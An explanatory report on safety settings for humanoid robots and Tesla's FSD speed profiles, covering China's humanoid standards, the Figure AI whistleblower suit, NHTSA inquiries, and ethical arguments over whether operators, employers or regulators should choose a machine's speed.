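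In an ordinary machine, the last step would be to cut the power. A walking humanoid would collapse without power, so the G1 has to stop and keep balancing. The software for this runs on a computer with no safety rating, and its failure rate is unknown. The engineers call this the fail-passive gap, because machine-safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless. The safety function depends on the same balancing controller that it may need to override.

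Sometimes the robot can't stop upright. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a "safe-stoppable envelope", the set of states from which a backup controller can reliably bring the robot to a stable position, and proposes a network that estimates whether the robot is still inside it. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds that forcing an upright stop can be worse than a controlled fall during a fast run or a sharp turn, or when both feet are off the ground. Its controller stopped a simulated G1 from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states and failed from about 6,500. When a stop was impossible, the software wrongly classified it as possible in 3.89% of cases.

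If the software determines that a fall is unavoidable, another controller can soften it. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* describes one called SafeFall, which delays the impact, spreads the force and protects the robot's most vulnerable parts. This limits repair costs, but the softest landing for the robot could be on top of a person. Someone has to decide in advance how the controller should choose between damaging the robot and endangering a bystander, and users won't be able to adjust that choice with a slider.

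The preference setting can also affect whether a stop succeeds. A robot set for long strides may spend more of each step in positions from which it can't stop, and one set to save energy may be less stable when told to stop. Li and colleagues tested pushes rather than emergency stops, so their results don't show how large this effect is. A manufacturer would have to repeat the stopping tests at every setting it allows.

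Until someone can certify the robot's own reaction, an integrator can keep people out of the area where it might fall. This works at any setting and doesn't rely on the network, but it rules out the work near people that many companies want a humanoid to do. Or the integrator can make the robot walk slowly enough that it can nearly always stop, which is one argument for the speed limits that regulators and companies have begun to consider.

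## Humanoid robots near people: a Chinese speed limit and a dispute at Figure AI

China's first national standards for humanoid robots recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. The country's market regulator announced its approval of the six standards on 15 October 2026, according to 新浪科技's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026), and they apply from 1 April 2027. The speed figure appears in 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), a Beijing Daily interview with E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which led the drafting of the part on motion control.

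### A "red line" in a voluntary standard

The same article calls 0.5 metres per second a safety "red line", but the limit is not legally binding in itself. Mandatory Chinese standards carry the code GB and voluntary ones GB/T, where the T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended". The motion-control part is GB/T 48317.4-2026, according to 东方财富网's *首批人形机器人国家标准发布 越疆参与起草两项标准* (2026), and RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) describes all six standards as recommended. The standard alone therefore doesn't prevent a company from selling a humanoid that walks past people at 1 metre per second. It can still bind a company indirectly if a customer writes it into a contract or a regulation refers to it.

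A firm whose robot exceeds the top speed could still claim to follow the standard if the clause uses "should" rather than "shall". Chinese standards, like ISO's, use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The motion-control part, for example, requires a robot to recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds, but only recommends that each joint's control cycle take no more than 1 millisecond, so a robot with a slower joint cycle can still comply. "Recommended top speed" suggests a "should", but "red line" suggests a "shall". The newspaper doesn't quote the clause or say which of the six standards contains it, so it's unclear which word applies.

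Robot makers played a large part in the drafting. 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准* (2026) reports that Dobot, a Shenzhen company with two humanoids in its range, helped write the parts on motion control and manipulation. E Lei says the figures came from repeated discussions with leading firms, startups and the organisations that would use the robots, but doesn't mention the people who would work beside them.

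E Lei also describes the figures as minimums rather than maximums, which is true of most of them. For example, a robot should be able to walk steadily at 1 metre per second or faster on flat ground without a load, and pick up rigid objects with one arm in at least 90% of attempts. But the speed near people is a maximum, set at half the walking speed the robot has to be capable of, so something has to slow the robot down when a person comes close.

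### One number or a limit that changes with distance

An inspector can check compliance with a fixed speed limit using a tape measure and a stopwatch. If the limit applies everywhere, the robot needs to measure only its own speed. If it applies only near people, the robot also has to detect them, and someone has to define "near". Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) is much more demanding because the robot needs a reliable measurement of its distance to the closest person and an estimate of how quickly it can stop, which for a humanoid changes from one step to the next.

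An invented example shows how much each rule slows the work. A humanoid carries boxes along a 20-metre aisle and walks back empty. At 1 metre per second, each round trip takes 40 seconds of walking and 20 seconds of handling boxes, so the robot makes 60 trips an hour. It takes 0.2 seconds to react to a stop command and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. A worker stands beside the middle of the aisle. The distance-based rule uses the ISO formula, with a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second for the worker and an allowance of 20 centimetres for intrusion and position errors. It limits the robot's total speed, not just its speed towards the worker.

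| Rule | What the robot has to measure | Trips per hour, worker 2 m from its path | Trips per hour, worker 0.5 m from its path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s everywhere | Its own speed | 36 | 36 |
| 0.5 m/s within 3 m of a person | Its own speed, and whether anyone is within 3 m | 52 | 50 |
| Limit that varies with distance | Its own speed, the distance to the nearest person and its stopping ability | 58 | 0 until the worker moves |

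When the worker is 2 metres away, the better sensors let the robot make six more trips an hour than the simpler rule does, but they add none at half a metre, where the formula doesn't let the robot move at all. The formula allows 0.25 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, 0.5 at about 1.55 metres and 1.0 at about 2.8 metres. The Chinese speed limit is therefore stricter than the formula when the robot is far from people and more lenient when it is close to them.

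Some of the jobs that companies want humanoids to do require this leniency. The Beijing Daily article introduces the standards with a robot that picks up a glass of water, walks 2 metres and hands it to someone in a chair. Under SSM, the robot would stop before the person could reach the glass.

A rule that lets the robot come this close should also keep a collision tolerable. By ISO/TS 15066, the standard for robot arms, the Chinese limit of 0.5 metres per second is slightly too fast for that. For a blow to the chest, the standard's formula and force limit would allow a 60-kilogram robot to move at 0.43 metres per second if half its mass counts, as it does for an arm's moving parts. If all its mass counts, which seems fairer for a machine that walks into someone with its whole body, the limit is 0.36 metres per second. The committee wrote these pain limits for fixed arms, but a firm still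 couldn't use them to justify the Chinese figure.

### The energy in a fall

A walking speed limit does even less about the possibility that the robot falls on somebody. The energy of a moving robot is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. An invented 60-kilogram humanoid has 7.5 joules at 0.5 metres per second and 30 joules at 1 metre per second. If it falls and its centre of mass drops by *h*, the fall releases *mgh*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a drop of 0.8 metres:

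60 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules

That is about 63 times the robot's kinetic energy when walking at the Chinese limit. A robot that falls while walking at 1 metre per second has about 500 joules in total, and halving its speed removes 22.5 joules, less than 5%.

A person in the way would rarely absorb all of this energy. Suppose the robot is 1.6 metres tall, with its mass spread evenly, and topples like a stiff pole. It would tilt 30 degrees before its head hit someone standing 80 centimetres in front of it, and by then the fall would have released about 63 joules. It would hit a worker kneeling 1.1 metres away at about 45 degrees, after releasing 138 joules. Only someone on the floor could absorb most of the 470 joules. Real robots also bend their knees or put out an arm, which softens the fall. But even 63 joules is more than eight times the robot's kinetic energy when it walks at 0.5 metres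 per second.

Above about 4 metres per second, a robot's forward motion has more energy than its fall, whatever the robot weighs, because mass appears in both formulas. Some humanoids are already much faster. China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026) describes Bolt, a 75-kilogram robot with a peak speed of 10 metres per second. At that speed its forward motion has 3,750 joules of energy, and slowing it to 0.5 metres per second near people would remove nearly all of that. The Chinese figure is sensible protection against a robot running into someone. But the choice between 1.0 and 0.5 metres per second matters far less than whether the robot stays on its feet.

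Walking slowly may make a fall less likely, and it gives people more time to step aside, but other settings can matter more. In Li and colleagues' simulated fall-recovery tests, changing the preference weights alone raised the share of robots that fell after strong pushes from 3% to 38%, and a limit on walking speed would not have changed those weights. A rule aimed at falls would have to cap how often the robot falls in a specified test, or keep people at least the robot's height away from it, which would prevent it from handing them anything.

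### The unfinished international standards

IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, found in a report on humanoids that most existing robot standards don't deal with this hazard because they assume machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without having to balance. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, including coping with falls, while fewer addressed standards.

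ISO is writing a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the work began in July 2025, and describes loss of stability as the new problem the group has to solve. In June 2026 the standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), was a committee draft, the stage at which the committee reviews the text. National standards bodies normally vote on a later version before ISO publishes it. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a European version that began in January 2026. If the European Union cites that version in its Official Journal, manufacturers who follow it will get the same legal advantage as those who follow ISO 10218.

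The draft covers only industrial settings. A humanoid in a shop or a home comes closer to the scope of ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for service robots. The same robot could therefore need to be assessed against one standard in a warehouse and another in a shop, even though it would fall with the same force in both. ISO 13482 is being revised, and the public enquiry on the draft of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), closed on 19 November 2024. The draft's listing gave 22 March 2026 as the publication date, but in April it still showed the standard as unpublished.

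China may fill some of the gap itself. 周 (2026), in *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见*, reports on a draft government plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety governance. The standards could include a limit on falls, although the published outline doesn't guarantee one.

### When the manufacturer decides alone

Until these standards are finished, a manufacturer has few outside figures to measure its humanoid against. A lawsuit gives one side's account of how Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoids for factories, warehouses and homes, made decisions about safety. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), Gruendel claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety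 concerns with executives. He also claims that it had dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

The most serious allegations concern impact tests on Figure 02, which later finished an 11-month deployment at a BMW plant. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* quotes the complaint as saying the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced impacts "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

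"Twenty times" the pain threshold could mean anything from 1,300 to 4,400 newtons, because the ISO/TS 15066 clamping limits range from 65 newtons for the face to 220 for the thighs and knees. Checking the claim would require the test records, including what the robot struck and where.

A limit on walking speed wouldn't have prevented the punch, since a robot can swing its arm while standing still. If a forearm and hand together weigh 3 kilograms and move at 5 metres per second, they have 37.5 joules of kinetic energy, five times as much as the whole 60-kilogram robot walking at 0.5 metres per second. Humanoids therefore need separate limits for their arms.

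Other allegations concern who had the final say on safety. Gruendel claims that chief engineer Kyle Edelberg gutted a safety plan that investors had seen before investing. He also says Figure removed a safety feature because Edelberg disliked how it looked. Safety meetings with chief executive Brett Adcock allegedly went from weekly to quarterly. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, adds that Figure allegedly had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. If this account is accurate, the head of safety could measure the danger and warn about it, but only executives who were also trying to get the robot to market could stop a change.

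Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told the broadcaster CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. According to the complaint, Figure cited a "change in direction" when it dismissed him on 2 September 2025. Both reasons could be true, but his lawyers will probably argue that neither was the real one. California law helps him somewhat, because courts presume retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of their complaining about working conditions, unless the employer can rebut it.

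More than a year later, in December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reported that no court had tested any of the claims at trial. Even a verdict might not settle whether the robot was too dangerous. One of the laws that Gruendel relies on protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, so he could win even if the robot was safer than he feared. He could also lose if the jury accepts that he performed poorly, no matter how hard the robot could hit. He is asking for lost pay, damages and penalties, none of which would limit the force of Figure's robots.

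Figure has replaced the model in the complaint with a newer one, Figure 03. Adcock has said that the company will sell robots to consumers only after it has proven them safe and reliable. As Modern Robotics & A.I. notes, nobody has independently tested Figure's demonstrations in homes, and without a finished international standard for robots that have to balance, the company can largely decide what counts as proof.

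## Speed profiles in Tesla's driver-assistance system

Tesla lets ordinary drivers choose how fast a learned controller drives on public roads. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. People drove nearly 2 billion miles with it in 2025, according to *Article 39*, Tesla's case for European approval. FSD's core neural network learned by imitating human driving. The driver picks one of five speed profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max. Tesla doesn't explain in its manual whether the profile is an input to the network, so FSD may not be a preference-conditioned policy in the strict sense, but it gives the driver similar control.

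### Five names without numbers

In Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the speed profile determines how fast the car drives and how often it changes lanes to gain speed, according to the Model S owner's manual.

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Under the speed limit | More cautious choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | No description | Slower lanes, few lane changes |
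| Standard | Normal, adjusted to the flow of traffic | No description |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent lane changes |

The manual gives no figure for how far above the limit any profile may go. The car's speed also depends on posted limits, nearby traffic, navigation data and records from other Teslas, so the same profile can produce different speeds on two roads with the same limit. One tester for the news site Teslarati, using one version of the software, had the impression that Hurry stayed within 10 mph of the limit on highways.

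Drivers know even less about the following distance. They once set it themselves, according to Singh's *Tesla to Add New 'Hurry' Mode to FSD Driving Profiles*. In 2021 Tesla replaced that setting with profiles called Chill, Standard and Assertive, which controlled both the distance and the driving style. It later renamed Assertive to Hurry. The current manual says only that FSD maintains a following distance, so a driver can't learn from it whether Mad Max follows more closely than Sloth.

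Whoever is driving can change the speed profile with a scroll button on the steering wheel, even while the car is moving. The manual lists no password or training requirement for this. The car keeps the choice for the next trip and links it to that driver's saved settings.

Tesla decides which profiles to offer and which one drivers start with. Sloth became the default for new owners in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026). In Australia, drivers who received version 14 in June 2026 could choose only the profiles from Sloth to Hurry, The Driven reported.

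### The speed setting Tesla removed

Before version 14 was released in October 2025, drivers could choose exactly how far above the speed limit FSD could go. According to the release notes quoted in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025), drivers now use the scroll wheel to select a profile instead, and more assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed.

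Many owners wanted the old setting back. In August 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, called a driver-set maximum "an anti pattern" and said Tesla was working on learning drivers' "implied preferences". Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy* reports that the owners' main objection is that they have to pay any speeding tickets. A columnist at Electrek (2026) argued that drivers should be able to set the speed if Tesla holds them responsible for it.

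A fixed offset, such as 10 mph over the limit, may suit a clear highway but not a foggy one. Learned preferences could adapt better. However, the most obvious evidence of what drivers prefer is when they press a pedal or change the profile. This evidence comes only from people inside the car, and a pedestrian who finds the car too fast has no way to give the software feedback.

The profiles also change with software updates, so a Tesla's balance between speed and caution can shift even if the driver keeps the same profile. Teslarati describes complaints that Standard was too fast, and a January 2026 drive in which Mad Max went 32 mph in a 35 mph zone while the traffic ahead pulled away. A robot arm's speed limit of 1.0 metre per second, by contrast, stays the same until somebody with the password changes it.

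### The recall over rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla sent some drivers software that let a car go through an all-way stop without stopping. Fifteen months later, it recalled 53,822 vehicles to remove the function. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists the conditions for this "rolling stop".

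The car could roll through an intersection without fully stopping if someone had enabled the function in the profile settings. It also had to be approaching at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h), on roads with limits of 30 mph or less, with good visibility and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. According to CarExpert, rolling through was part of the Assertive profile, which also kept a smaller gap to the car in front.

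Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only with a clear view, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). Many careful human drivers do the same. But several of the conditions depended on the car's cameras. If the cameras missed a cyclist, the software would treat the intersection as clear and the car would roll into it. A full stop would have given the driver and the cyclist time to notice each other. At 5.6 mph, the car covers 2.5 metres for every second the driver takes to react.

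*Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, a page on Tesla's website, says the company issued the recall "proactively". The recall report shows that Tesla met NHTSA about the function on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on the recall on 20 January. Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, said the company had decided that a safety defect existed.

Tesla's remedy was a free software update that disabled the function, sent over the air from early February. Owners who liked rolling stops could not keep them in the new software by accepting the risk. The owner's choice had been the first condition for a rolling stop, but Tesla still classified the behaviour as a defect. Other people at the intersection had never agreed to the setting, and the stop sign was there partly to protect them.

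The recall is weaker as a legal precedent, because Tesla made the decision itself and no court ruled on what owners may choose. Compliance with a stop sign is also unusually easy to judge, since the car either stops or doesn't. For speed, a regulator has to decide whether driving 1 mph over the limit is a defect or only driving 20 mph over. NHTSA has treated speed as grounds for a recall before. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with FSD, partly because the software did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

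### What happened to the "Mad Max" inquiry

On 24 October 2025, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information about the Mad Max mode, after drivers reported on social media that cars using it might exceed speed limits. The agency added that the human driver was "fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic laws. According to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, but a week earlier it had reposted a message praising how the mode weaved through traffic.

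Tesla also puts the responsibility on the driver. In the release notes for Mad Max, which Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* reproduces, the company warns that FSD's speed may differ from the limit and that the driver must control the speed at all times.

This inquiry is separate from a formal investigation that NHTSA had opened on 7 October. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concern cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. The agency may also consider other violations, which could include speeding.

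In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent in December, NHTSA asks Tesla which software the car was running in each incident, whether FSD was on, what alerts the driver received and how fast the car was going at the first alert. It doesn't ask which speed profile the driver had selected. Tesla could add the profile under "other material details" in the timeline it must provide for each crash, but it doesn't have to report the profile for the other incidents. Without the profiles, the agency can't tell whether red-light violations are more common in Mad Max than in Sloth.

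Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. The company told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could process about 300 a day, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). NHTSA gave it until 23 February for most of the questions. In March, the agency extended the deadline to 13 April for the questions about Tesla's tests and software changes. Neither extension mentions Mad Max, and NHTSA has announced no finding about the profile. Also in March, NHTSA stepped up a separate FSD investigation into cameras in poor visibility, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Carrier Management (2026).

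NHTSA's emphasis on the driver is hard to reconcile with the 2022 recall over rolling stops. Its October investigation focuses on whether FSD does unexpected things that leave the driver too little time to intervene. Mad Max looks fairly harmless by that standard, because a driver who picks it expects speed and can turn it down. But owners who enabled rolling stops also knew what they had chosen and could press the brake. If their choice didn't excuse that feature, choosing Mad Max shouldn't by itself excuse software that ignores a speed limit.

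### What data on the profiles would show

Neither Tesla nor NHTSA has published figures on how often drivers select each profile or how often cars crash in each one. The public evidence is anecdotal. One Teslarati writer describes using Mad Max in a 55 mph zone where traffic was moving in the low to mid-80s, then switching down to Hurry when the car tried to overtake on the right. Such accounts show that some drivers adjust the profile to the traffic, but people who write about their cars may not be typical drivers.

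Tesla does publish crash figures for FSD as a whole. In *Article 39*, it reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than in Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that drivers may turn FSD on in easier conditions, which would make it look safer. It breaks the figures down by type of road, time period and whether FSD was driving, but not by profile, so they would not show if Mad Max were much more dangerous than Sloth.

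The same document asks European regulators to let FSD exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic. Tesla examined 708 random samples of European driving in which FSD was above the limit it had detected. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median of the traffic around it. Keeping pace with traffic may well reduce conflicts between cars, but it doesn't protect someone changing a tyre on the hard shoulder beside fast traffic.

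Publishing only crashes per mile for each profile could mislead people. In an invented example, the Mad Max profile is 50% more dangerous than Sloth on every type of road.

| | Sloth | Mad Max |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per 10 million highway miles | 2 | 3 |
| Crashes per 10 million city miles | 10 | 15 |
| Share of miles on highways | 20% | 90% |
| Crashes per 10 million miles overall | 8.4 | 4.2 |

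Mad Max appears twice as safe overall because drivers use it mainly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer. A useful comparison would separate the results by road type, speed limit, traffic and weather, and would include how far the car was over the limit and any injuries to people outside it. At the highway rates in the table, Tesla would need about 400 million highway miles in each profile for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Its drivers covered more than a billion highway miles with FSD in 2025, so Tesla may already have enough data, at least for the popular profiles.

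Even then, people in a hurry may both choose Mad Max and pay less attention to the road. The change of default in January 2026 offers a comparison that avoids this problem. Owners who started using FSD just before the change should resemble those who started just after it, so a difference in their crash rates would come largely from the default, provided that Tesla didn't change much else at the same time. Tesla could get a more reliable answer by randomly assigning new owners Sloth or Chill as the default and letting them switch.

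### A site that nobody assesses

The driver gains from a faster car, as an employer gains from a faster factory robot, but the driver's gain may be small. Driving 2 miles of a 30 mph street at 40 mph saves one minute. Suppose a child steps out 30 metres ahead, and the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 mph, it stops in about 26 metres. From 40 mph, it needs about 41 metres and is still going 27 mph when it reaches the child.

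Drivers have more to lose in a crash than a plant manager does when a robot arm hits somebody, so they have a reason to be careful that many employers lack. But a driver has a seat belt and airbags, while a child outside the car has no protection and didn't choose the profile. A worker beside a robot arm can at least find out which setting it is using and complain to a supervisor. Pedestrians can't see which profile a car is using and have no such contact with its driver.

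An integrator assesses a robot's factory cell, but nobody assesses each street where a Tesla might drive. The closest equivalent to the integrator's limit is the posted speed limit, which a public authority can set to suit a particular road and the people on it. A separate safety function enforces the limit on a robot arm, but the posted limit is only one of several things that influence FSD's speed, and the faster profiles can exceed it.

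School zones show what that can mean for exposed persons. Their lower speed limits typically apply when children are arriving or leaving. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis, which use the company's automated driving system, break those limits. The agency estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, with no crashes. The evidence is thin, and the petition itself contributes three videos. But a driverless taxi has no human driver to hold "fully responsible" for its speed, so Tesla can't give the answer it gives about Mad Max. According to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026), NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition.

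## Arguments for giving the setting to operators, employers or certifiers

Tesla leaves the choice of speed to the driver, while Universal Robots divides it between the integrator and the operator. Neither arrangement shows who ought to choose. The claims are simple to compare at the bench from the first section, where an arm hands parts to a worker and the risk assessment covers speeds up to 1.0 metre per second.

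### The operator bears the risk

People should control the risks to their own bodies, and the operator works all day with a hand near the robot's arm. The operator also knows which parts snag and when a colleague is likely to lean in. If both points are right, the operator should choose the robot's speed.

Jason Millar makes a similar argument about self-driving cars. In The Conversation, Millar compares the driver to a cancer patient, who decides whether to have chemotherapy and whose doctors respect that choice within reason. Millar accuses designers who decide in advance whom a car should endanger of "paternalism by design". In an article for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), Millar calls such a device a moral proxy, because it acts on behalf of whoever set it. Millar argues that designers should therefore explain what each setting implies and let people choose explicitly. On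 the arm, a label such as "stops within 30 centimetres" would explain the setting better than "faster".

The medical comparison fails when other people are within the robot's reach. A patient who refuses chemotherapy mainly affects their own health, but an operator who speeds up the arm also endangers a colleague behind the rack, who has an equal claim to control the risk. This objection applies only to raising the speed. If everyone within reach can lower the speed and nobody can override them, the arm runs at the speed the most cautious person accepts. If three people would accept up to 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 metres per second, it runs at 0.5.

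Production targets are another problem, because an operator with a quota may have almost no room to slow down. An operator who holds the setting may also get the blame for an accident. Writing in Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation describes a forklift whose automatic braking fails to recognise a colleague, with no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. It insists that responsibility must stay with those who design, make and deploy such machines. Operators who are allowed to slow a robot arm therefore shouldn't be held responsible for failing to do so.

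Operators also get used to danger, and they may read too much into a clean record. Suppose the arm injures its operator on average once in 5,000 shifts at one speed and once in 2,500 at a faster one. The chance of working 1,000 shifts, or four to five years, without an injury is 82% at the lower speed and 67% at the higher, so most operators would have a clean record at either speed. An employer with 50 such benches would expect 10 injuries in that time at the lower speed and 20 at the higher, so it could detect the difference in risk.

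### A dial for the passengers of a car

Lawyers and philosophers have examined a similar dispute about cars in more detail. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a self-driving car with a dial that runs from "altruist" through "impartial" to "egoist". The passenger sets it in advance, and the car follows the setting if a crash becomes unavoidable.

In the continuous version, the dial's position *x* is the weight on the passenger's life, and 1 − *x* is the weight on the life of someone outside. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and chooses the action with the lower result. Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and driving on has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, driving on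 would score 0.28 and the car would drive on, although an impartial car (*x* = 0.5) would still swerve.

One legal argument for the dial rests on the defence of necessity, which excuses some harm done to escape a serious danger. A driver who saves their own life at a stranger's expense may have this defence. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance may not, because the programmer isn't in danger. Contissa and colleagues argue that a dial returns the choice, and the possible excuse, to the passenger whose life is at stake. An employer who sets a robot arm's speed from an office seems much more like the programmer than the passenger, and is usually protecting output rather than a life.

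Even in this proposal, which favours personal choice, somebody other than the passenger has to set a permitted range. With *x* at 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 10% risk of death, because 0.95 × 0.10 is more than 0.05 × 1. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to accept. If the dial allowed an illegal choice, the manufacturer would be liable as well as the passenger. Contissa and colleagues also expect higher insurance premiums for selfish settings.

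Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller instead argued in 2017 for one mandatory setting for all cars. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Thoma explains the problem they identified: each driver may choose a selfish setting even though all of them would prefer everyone to choose an altruistic one. In an invented example, everyone's yearly risk of death is 2 in a million if all cars are altruistic and 3 in a million if all are selfish. A single selfish driver among altruists has a risk of 1 in a million, and a single altruist among selfish drivers has a risk of 4 in a million. The selfish setting therefore lowers a driver's own risk by 1 in a million whatever the others do, so everyone chooses it and faces a risk of 3 in a million instead of 2.

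Competing employers can face the same problem. Two workshops that bid for the same contract may each speed up their arms to offer a lower price. If both do it, neither gains an advantage and both have more injuries. A speed limit that applies to both workshops would prevent this, but letting each choose its own setting wouldn't.

Critics of mandatory settings call them paternalistic, but Thoma points out that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs. The speed of a robot arm beside a colleague is at most partly the operator's to choose. A more practical objection is that mandatory settings could put buyers off. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a survey in the UK and Japan, found that people were less willing to buy a driverless car with any of the mandatory settings it tested than one with no setting specified.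 If driverless cars prevent crashes, fewer sales could lead to more deaths. Similarly, a very strict robot rule could leave workers lifting heavy parts by hand. But answers about an imaginary car are weak evidence of what factories would buy.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings. That position is hard to apply to a robot arm, which has to move at some speed. According to *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, German law forbids an autonomous car from considering personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering somebody's life, though the law doesn't define those characteristics. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book Hölzer reviews in *Enter Technico* (2025), think the public has to decide whom such cars should save.

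A robot's speed affects people all day, so ordinary driving is a closer comparison than rare, unavoidable crashes. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) note that ordinary driving constantly shifts risk between road users, and that braking doesn't avoid the question of how to share it. In their representative German survey, people wanted cars to do more than avoid collisions, and were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit others. This is a reason not to assume that every operator who controls the setting would be selfish, but the people surveyed had no production target to meet.

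### The employer can move the bench

A sensible speed depends on what an extra part is worth and what an injury costs, and the employer is best placed to judge both. The employer can also change the layout of the cell, while an operator with a slider can only choose between extra parts and clearance. Raising the speed from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second adds 86 parts an hour and 30 centimetres of stopping distance. If the employer moves the bench back by 30 centimetres and has the cell reassessed, it may get the extra parts without reducing the clearance.

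The objection to employer control is that the employer keeps the gain while someone else gets hurt. In the earlier compensation example, the employer gained 3,000 dollars a year from running faster because it paid less than half of the injury costs. A supporter can reply that if the insurer charged more than 3,000 dollars a year extra for the faster setting, the employer would save money by running the robot slowly. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge selfish drivers more in much the same way. The insurer would need reliable logs of the setting, and the surcharge would have to reflect the worker's losses as well as the insurer's own. Even then, the worker would depend on someone estimating the risk correctly.

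Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, offered a more general way to choose between the parties in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He proposed that the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost, should pay for it. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff asked who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them, and to act on the result.

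The answer depends on the hazard. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 identical arms in different factories.

| Hazard | Cost if the manufacturer prevents it | Cost if the employers prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| In 20 of the cells, a gap in the rack can trap a hand | 400,000 euros to pad all 1,000 arms | 10,000 euros to move 20 racks |
| In every cell, the arm's elbow swings wide at one slider position | 50,000 euros for a software update | 3,000,000 euros for 1,000 extra scanners |

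The employers should deal with the racks and the manufacturer with the elbow. The operator may be able to prevent an injury most cheaply when something changes without warning, such as when a colleague kneels beside the bench, because slowing the robot for a minute reduces output by only a few parts. Applied this way, Calabresi's test supports dividing control of a single robot among several parties.

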